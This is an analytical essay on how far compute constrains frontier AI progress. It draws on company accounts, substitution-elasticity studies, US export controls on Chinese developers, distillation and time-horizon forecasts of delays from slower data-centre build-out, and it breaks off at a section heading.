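Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has. It still withholds most of its chips from paying customers, even though each dollar it spent on serving them in the first half of 2026 brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, infers that the company values research compute above the revenue that the same compute would earn. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns only what Anthropic believes. A company could forgo that revenue because research compute produces rapid progress, or because it fears what would happen if a rival had more.

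OpenAI appears to have shifted its compute spending away from research and development. Gan cites estimates that this work took about three-quarters of the spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute not used to serve paying customers rose from at least 62 per cent in 2025 to at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026, though this includes free users. The proportion of a new data centre that goes to research is evidently not fixed. Anthropic estimates that only about 6 per cent of its research compute goes to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

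Masley predicts that a shortage of data centres would mainly hurt ordinary users. Anthropic already rations its customers, which supports the prediction for a small shortage. But paying and free users together use at most about a third of its compute, so a shortage of more than that share would have to cut into research even if Anthropic shut down every public service.

AI developers now use some inference to do research work. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly staff costs, excluding share awards, in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives the same pace for OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Customer prices overstate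 how many chips this takes, because Anthropic's serving costs are only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Some of the internal use is also for sales and operations rather than research. Still, Anthropic told investors that compute for internal use is "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

### Two estimates from the same data

For large changes in compute, the elasticity of substitution matters more than spending shares. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from data on four developers, ending in 2024 and starting in different years: DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI in 2016, Anthropic in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25.

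Their method relies on the fact that computing became much cheaper over these years while researchers' pay rose. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix, whatever the prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

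K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Each company has its own constant, so the comparison is between different years at the same company. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and staff are therefore strong substitutes: when wages double relative to the price of compute, developers use about six times as much compute per employee.

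Whitfill and Wu then estimate the version in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. They do this by adding the logarithm of training compute to the equation, and the elasticity falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

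A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% relative to wages while a company keeps the same number of researchers. The company uses 100 times as much research compute, and its largest training run is also 100 times as big. If compute is the input, its use rose a hundredfold when its relative price fell tenfold, so the elasticity is 2. If near-frontier experiments are the input, each one needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of experiments, so the elasticity is zero.

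Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. For the last row of the table, they predicted relative prices from local pay for skilled workers. This reduces the risk that the result reflects some other change, such as researchers becoming more productive, that raised both wages and the use of compute.

| Data or method | Elasticity between compute and staff | Elasticity between near-frontier experiments and staff |
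|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the right-hand column but overstates the agreement in the left. There, calculating the price of compute differently gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is below 1 and so turns strong substitutes into mild complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67 and can't exclude 1 either. The finding that chips and people are substitutes is therefore fragile even before allowing for the size of frontier models.

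The near-zero estimates are steadier, but this is partly because of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They had no separate figures for research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation, as a control and, divided by three, as the measure of research compute. The fact that this version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

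Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Reliable wage data came only from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for three years, OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with figures from job advertisements and salary websites. They do not fully favour either version. The simpler one uses better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the answer.

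### How much compute goes to experiments

Later estimates suggest that the one-third ratio of research to training compute was far too low for OpenAI itself. The press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the $3 billion covered much more than the runs that produced finished models. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Whitfill and Wu applied their ratio to the compute behind released models, so they assumed a ratio of one third for OpenAI in 2024, while the best later estimate is about nine.

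An error of the same size every year would not affect either elasticity, because the equation compares changes. But the ratio of experimental compute to final-run compute changes over time. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even as OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If experiments had also been outgrowing final runs during the years that Whitfill and Wu studied, the estimate of 2.58 would be too low. The near-zero estimate depends directly on the number of experiments, so it could be wrong by a large amount and should count for very little as a measurement.

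The split also matters for competition between developers. Epoch AI points out that if exploration costs much more than the final run, a rival that learns what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Experiments in one company's data centre may therefore speed up other companies too, through published papers, departing staff or the knowledge that something is possible.

### Dividing past progress between chips and methods

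Researchers have also estimated how much of the past improvement in AI came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but they still attributed more of the total improvement to growth in compute than to better methods. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported that training a model to the standard of GPT-2 took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, which means efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

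Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the particular inventions behind such gains. The rate that Ho and colleagues measured implies a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed major innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

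Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by repeating comparisons at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, grows with training compute. Most other innovations they tested gave about the same proportional benefit at any size. By extrapolating to frontier scale, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the move to transformers. Methods for small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed.

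This considerably changes how much progress is credited to compute and how much to better methods. Training compute has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If each doubling counts equally, extra compute provided about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute, improvements that would have helped at any size provided about 17 per cent, and methods that needed large training runs to be effective provided about 22 per cent. These shares are only approximate because the growth rates cover different periods.

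The transformer shows why such shares can mislead. A shortage of giant data centres in 2017 would probably not have prevented its invention, but it would have made the transformer much less valuable. Conversely, many recent improvements came from experiments that used a great deal of compute, yet this accounting credits them to methods. The shares describe past gains from a period when chips, staff and ideas all grew together, and one cannot assume that any two would have grown as fast without the third.

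### What researchers report

For *The Main Resource Is the Human* (Musser and colleagues, 2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than 400 AI researchers what limits their work. They tended to see talent as a more important constraint than compute, and CSET advised policymakers not to expect too much from restrictions on computing resources.

That survey is better evidence about the many researchers whom a giant data centre would not affect than about the few who would use one. It covered the AI field in general, and very few of the world's AI researchers worked at frontier developers. Someone who tests ideas on a handful of chips can honestly rank talent first even if a researcher at OpenAI has to wait weeks for a place on a cluster. The survey also predates today's largest data centres.

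The more recent surveys of Anthropic staff and of technical workers by METR asked how much AI tools had raised people's productivity, not whether they would rather have more chips or more colleagues. The nearest current testimony is Anthropic's statement to investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). However, the company was referring to customer demand, and it was also asking those investors to accept commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute. A survey asking laboratory researchers how much slower they would work with half their chips would be more useful.

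### From company accounts to one more data centre

Epoch AI estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of this, or 2 to 3 million. A new site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Huawei has at Horinger, would have increased OpenAI's compute by 3 to 5 per cent. If OpenAI had divided the new chips among its activities as before, and the weights from Anthropic's accounts also applied to OpenAI, its research effort would have risen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent.

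This calculation treats a spending share as a causal effect, which company accounts cannot establish. Developers buy chips because they expect progress, and progress brings in the customers and investors who pay for more chips. Spending and progress would therefore rise together even if the latest data centre had contributed little. Anthropic also buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes the two even harder to separate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt a company in this position. Developers who sign such contracts clearly value compute, but for future sales as much as for future research.

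The accounts also do not link any building to any result. Anthropic moves work around within a single pool of chips, so a new site that serves only customers can free older chips for research. The 100,000 may not be extra either, because a developer that lost one site might rent the same capacity elsewhere.

Anthropic did something similar in the third quarter of 2026. It needed more compute than it had arranged under multi-year contracts, so it rented $5 billion of compute on short terms at a much higher price. Largely for that reason, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. But it still got the chips, some of which would presumably have gone to other customers if it had not been willing to pay more.

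## Export controls: what happened when Chinese developers faced limits on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have kept building models with whatever chips they could get. These restrictions come closer to testing how a developer would fare with far fewer chips than its competitors, which company accounts cannot show.

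### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS defined an advanced chip by its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia designed products that fell just below the limits. BIS closed this gap in October 2023, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The new rule also restricted sales to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

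In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A Chinese company still needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, as BIS guidance confirmed (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the same chips freely and rent them to Chinese developers over the internet.

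President Trump loosened the controls further in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. By the end of May, BIS had approved 879,000 chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But suppliers had delivered none by May and very few by July, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The loosening is therefore almost no evidence of what Chinese developers would do with more chips.

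BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

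The new rule exempts chips that run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. The exemption could matter a lot because the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. ByteDance owns TikTok and also builds advanced AI models.

Congress may impose stricter export controls. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills, none of which is law yet, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require a way of tracking exported chips, and restrict chipmaking tools more tightly.

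### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute mostly fall between 10 and 15 per cent. Epoch AI's figure for chips added since 2022 is at the bottom of that range, while Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 15 per cent, against 70 per cent for the United States. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports two separate estimates of China's total made in spring 2026. One analyst counted chips and the other added up the work that Chinese companies needed chips to do, and their results were 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, though the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork. Google alone holds about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

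The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the total had reached 4.6 million by October, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training AI. This ratio is best read as a rough estimate for training alone. It cannot cover all the chips each country uses, because 16 times 4.6 million is more than three times the world's entire stock at the end of 2025.

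The gap in capability looks much smaller. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. IFP's estimate for 2026 is six and a half months.

Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has named the chip controls as the company's main obstacle. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China's domestic clusters of smuggled chips fall far short of the demand for training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. These statements could be partly an excuse or a plea for subsidies, but the licence applications also suggest a shortage. The 3.4 million chips requested in six months would have more than doubled China's compute as ChinaTalk estimated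 it that spring. Buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, so the applications are an imperfect measure of demand.

### Money, smuggled chips and rented ones

The controls may not have caused the seven-month lag. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rule took effect, so it cannot show whether the lag was smaller before. Chinese developers would probably have had less compute than American ones anyway, because they have less money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend $764 billion on capital projects in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

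The controls also failed to keep many of the chips out of China. Chinese companies could still use chips bought before October 2022 and those Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. Smugglers also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and its middle estimate is equal to about a third of China's compute. Trade statistics are consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

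*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to China through university purchases and intermediaries in South-East Asia. One prosecution shows how hard these routes are to police. In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in the region to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, as described in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, staff showed the officer dummy servers with labels peeled from the real ones. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

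Chinese developers also rented chips abroad, which was legal. IFP estimates that these rented chips supply 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips 22 per cent. ChinaTalk's model puts the rented share at only about a fifth of the total, but at a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers were trained on Blackwell chips, which those developers could obtain only by renting or smuggling. The export controls therefore withheld far less compute than the rules implied.

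The November rule may change this. According to ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that BIS cuts off would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much BIS will cut off accounts for about half the spread in the results, more than any other unknown.

Huawei makes too few chips to fill the gap soon, partly because of the controls on equipment and components. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But shutting Nvidia out of China also gives Huawei a protected market where it can improve its chips, which The Business Times considers the best surviving argument against the controls. If that argument is right, China will eventually have more compute because of the policy, even though it has less now.

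### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, some of which they invent themselves. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, describes their innovations as a response to the shortage. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan linked China's focus on efficient models to limited compute and capital.

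Developers also get methods from competitors through published papers and departing staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also lists gossip between researchers and attempts to reconstruct a breakthrough from public information. Soon after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own.

Distillation is a more direct route. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model can then acquire skills that the stronger model's developer discovered through expensive experiments. This takes far less compute than discovering those skills independently, although training and running the resulting model still requires chips.

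American officials consider distillation a major cause of China's progress. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of the apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum describing "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by entities mainly in China. China has rejected such accusations.

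Heffernan reports IFP's finding that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of it. The first figure looks reasonable, because larger training runs and better algorithms together raise effective compute at the frontier about tenfold a year, which makes a 16-fold gap worth about 14 months. The second is harder to accept as it stands. Any other help that Chinese developers get, from borrowed ideas to uncounted chips, would also shorten the measured lag, as would any tuning of models for the tests in the index.

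### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company little known outside China, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. It rivalled the best American models, and word spread that training had cost only $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

The $6 million was for V3, the model that DeepSeek developed further to make R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report on the model. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the total covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

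Sceptics saw DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the controls had failed. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) cite R1 and a Tencent model as evidence that clever methods can produce leading models on chips that comply with export rules. Sceptics also argue that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive, so the controls strengthened a competitor they were supposed to hold back.

Defenders of the controls reply that the $6 million is not comparable with an American company's research budget. If final runs took about a tenth of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, its total compute bill was nearer $60 million. They add that R1 did not test the controls as they stood in 2025, because the October 2023 rule had already barred the H800. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the controls, argues that a lack of compute holds those developers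 back, and that they have stayed close through loopholes and distillation.

The defenders have the stronger argument on whether compute matters. Better methods get more out of each chip, so a company with excellent methods gains at least as much from extra chips as a company with poor ones. But the sceptics are right that controls aimed at the largest clusters left DeepSeek enough chips to come within months of the frontier. Nobody knows whether scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive, because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done with 20,000 chips.

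DeepSeek has not repeated the shock of R1. According to Heffernan, its models and those of Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba continued to rank highly on public leaderboards in 2026. American models have still kept the lead on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal. Chinese developers have so far relied on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. If V5 succeeds, it will show that Huawei's chips are good enough for frontier training, though not that Huawei can make enough of them for the whole industry.

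### Whether compute measures military danger

The controls are officially meant to protect national security, but Gupta and Reddie argue that compute is a poor guide to the threat from AI systems. They use the term "LLM mirage", after large language models, for the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. Many militarily useful systems need very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Gupta and Reddie also describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

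Gupta and Reddie also object that the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so it could move the threshold whenever commercial priorities changed. The January 2026 rule partly supports this objection. Some of its conditions concern security and military use, but several others protect American customers' supply. For example, exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders in the United States, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Gupta and Reddie would base controls on what a system can do, as measured by regularly updated tests.

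The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds an economic argument. As freely downloadable models need less compute to run, Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data that improves later systems. Limits on training compute would do little to stop this.

The objection is convincing for drones and targeting systems, because no practical limit on chips could keep models that small out of an army's hands. It is weaker for the catastrophes that concern opponents of data centres, which mostly involve very capable general models. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. In this dangerous capability, at least, the developers with the most compute were also ahead. A specialised biological model might be an exception, since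 it could be dangerous without being large.

### What a shortage of chips seems to cost

The episode supports the claim that less compute means slower capability, but the effect looks modest for the size of the shortage. If a 16-fold gap in training compute produces a lag of six and a half months, each halving of compute delays a developer by about 1.6 months. A developer with 10 per cent less compute would be about a week behind. These figures are averages over a very large gap, and they assume that the chip shortage caused the whole lag, although lack of money and the language or focus of Chinese models may have contributed.

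American frontier developers would probably suffer more from a shortage. They have no stronger model to distil and fewer outside breakthroughs to copy, so the 13-month figure is a better guide for them. Using that figure doubles the delay from each halving of computing power to just over three months, and the delay from losing 10 per cent to about two weeks.

A worldwide restriction would also differ from the export controls by slowing American companies, which have used much larger clusters to make discoveries that Chinese developers then drew on. If clusters stopped growing everywhere, there would be fewer of these discoveries, and Chinese developers would slow down as well. A halt in the United States alone would at first slow China for the same reason, but it would also give Chinese developers time to close the gap and let them rent chips in Malaysia that American companies would otherwise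 have outbid them for.

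## Forecasts: how much delay a slower build-out would bring

Estimates of the delay from slowing the build-out range from a few hours to several years. The longest come from a forecast in which compute drives almost all progress, and the shortest come from estimates about a single state or company.

### Two trends with nearly the same slope

The forecast measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 50 per cent reliability succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons at this reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

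Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compare this trend with growth in OpenAI's compute for training and experiments. They estimate OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then convert dollars into FLOP with some guesswork about which chips the company used and how fully it used them. Both trends are close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with nearly the same slope, so OpenAI's compute also doubled roughly every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

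To argue that compute drives time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues start from effective compute:

Y = F(A × T)

Y is the time horizon and F can be any smooth function, while A and T again stand for algorithmic efficiency and training compute. It follows that

growth of Y = e × (growth of T + growth of A)

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. For algorithmic efficiency they use the same equation as Whitfill and Wu, but with experimental compute, E, as the only research input:

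dA/dt = θ × A^φ × E^λ

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles within months at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E. That multiple is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total, so both grow at the same rate, g. The equations then combine into

growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/(1 − φ)) × g

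Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, so e must have been constant too, or the time-horizon trend would have bent. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and use a return to research of about 0.95, which gives a combined multiplier of 0.89. A multiplier close to 1 is consistent with the nearly equal slopes of the two trends.

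Two exponential trends can't establish that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially, by about 1.6-fold a year, and a model with labour as the only input would have fitted the same trend. The causal claim depends on the model's equations, especially on leaving staff out of the equation for algorithmic efficiency.

### A check on two families of models

If e is constant, models that share the same methods but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

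They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after accounting for those levels (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest version with less data than it could have used. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens at the top fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

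The check covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also does not test the equation for algorithmic efficiency, because comparing models built with the same methods can show the effect of extra training compute but not how much experimental compute developers need to find better methods.

### From compute to dates

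To forecast compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast extends the 2029–2030 growth rate indefinitely and assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as before. The slowdown comes entirely from OpenAI's budget, not from a moratorium or other legal limit.

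On these assumptions, models complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. One-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability are delayed by only about two years. A working week and a working month are about two doublings apart, so the extra two years of delay imply that each doubling takes roughly a year and a half after the slowdown.

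The forecast depends heavily on whether extra compute helps larger models as much as smaller ones. If it helps them less, as the flattening curve suggests, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

Recent progress has been faster than the forecast assumed. In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR based this on Epoch Capabilities Index scores, including those of unreleased models, so it is only indirect evidence about time horizons. But if time horizons had doubled every three and a half months since October 2025, they would now be about four times as long as the old trend implies. At that pace, models would reach one-month tasks during 2027,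 before the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute had begun, and the four-year delay would almost disappear.

### One year at half the usual growth

Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of eight hours. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach about 26 hours after a year. If compute grows at half its usual rate, each doubling takes 14 months, and the horizon reaches about 14.5 hours after a year. On the normal trend, it would have reached 14.5 hours after six months. A year of half the usual growth therefore delays progress by six months, and a year of no growth delays it by twelve. If compute then returns to its usual growth rate, the developer stays that far behind the normal trend.

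This effect is much larger than the one estimated from export controls on China. In the forecast, a developer that permanently has half as much compute falls about seven months behind. The evidence from China implied a delay of 1.6 months for each halving, or just over three months for a leading developer with no stronger model to learn from. The main reason for the difference is that, in the forecast, a chip shortage both shrinks training runs and slows the improvement of methods, because the developer can run fewer experiments. The estimates from China assume that methods keep improving at the usual rate. A real developer probably falls between the two, since it learns partly from its own experiments and partly from other developers.

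### If AI does the research

The result depends on the assumption that compute, but not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that included human researchers, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and letting staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so the delay in the example falls from six months to about five and a half. The difference is small because training compute still raises capability directly and staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

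AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human staff, even without new data centres. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop working once a self-sustaining acceleration began.

In its report, METR attributes most of the faster progress at Anthropic to AI doing AI research, and says it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

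More chips could also explain some of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute more than quadrupled in a year, while the compute behind the forecast grew 3.3-fold a year. Still, the evidence weakens the case for treating compute as the only research input. If compute growth accounted for half of all progress, and AI researchers on existing chips for the rest, a year at half the usual compute growth would delay progress by three months instead of six.

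### A ban in one state

Masley reports a far smaller estimate from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan thinks a one-year ban on data centres in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the figure, but we can use the forecast's proportional rule to work out what would produce such a short delay.

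The delay depends mainly on how many of the year's new chips the ban would stop, which varies greatly by state. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects Texas to have nearly 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. The average state's share is 2 per cent.

The table applies the rule to a developer whose compute would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year. It assumes the developer spreads its new chips across the states as the industry does and can't move any blocked project.

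| Share of the year's new chips lost | Example | Delay at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 per cent | A state with very few data centres | about 8 hours |
| 2 per cent | An average state | about 4 days |
| 30 per cent | Texas | about 2.4 months |
| 50 per cent | Half of all new capacity | about 4.3 months |
| 100 per cent | A complete halt | 12 months |

Losing half of the new chips delays the developer by less than the six months in the earlier example, because its compute still more than doubles over the year. On a logarithmic scale, that is well over half its usual growth.

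Narayanan's figure fits a state with almost no data centres. It could also fit an average state if developers built everything they had planned for later years, because the missing chips would be a shrinking share of the total. The delay from a ban in an average state would then fall from four days to about 31 hours one year after the ban ended, and to under 10 hours after two. For Texas, it would fall from 2.4 months to about three weeks after one year. Chips stockpiled during a ban, known as a compute overhang, could make up the shortfall sooner.

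A state's share of construction is only a rough guide to its importance for frontier AI, because a developer may have a large part of its training capacity on one campus.

### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

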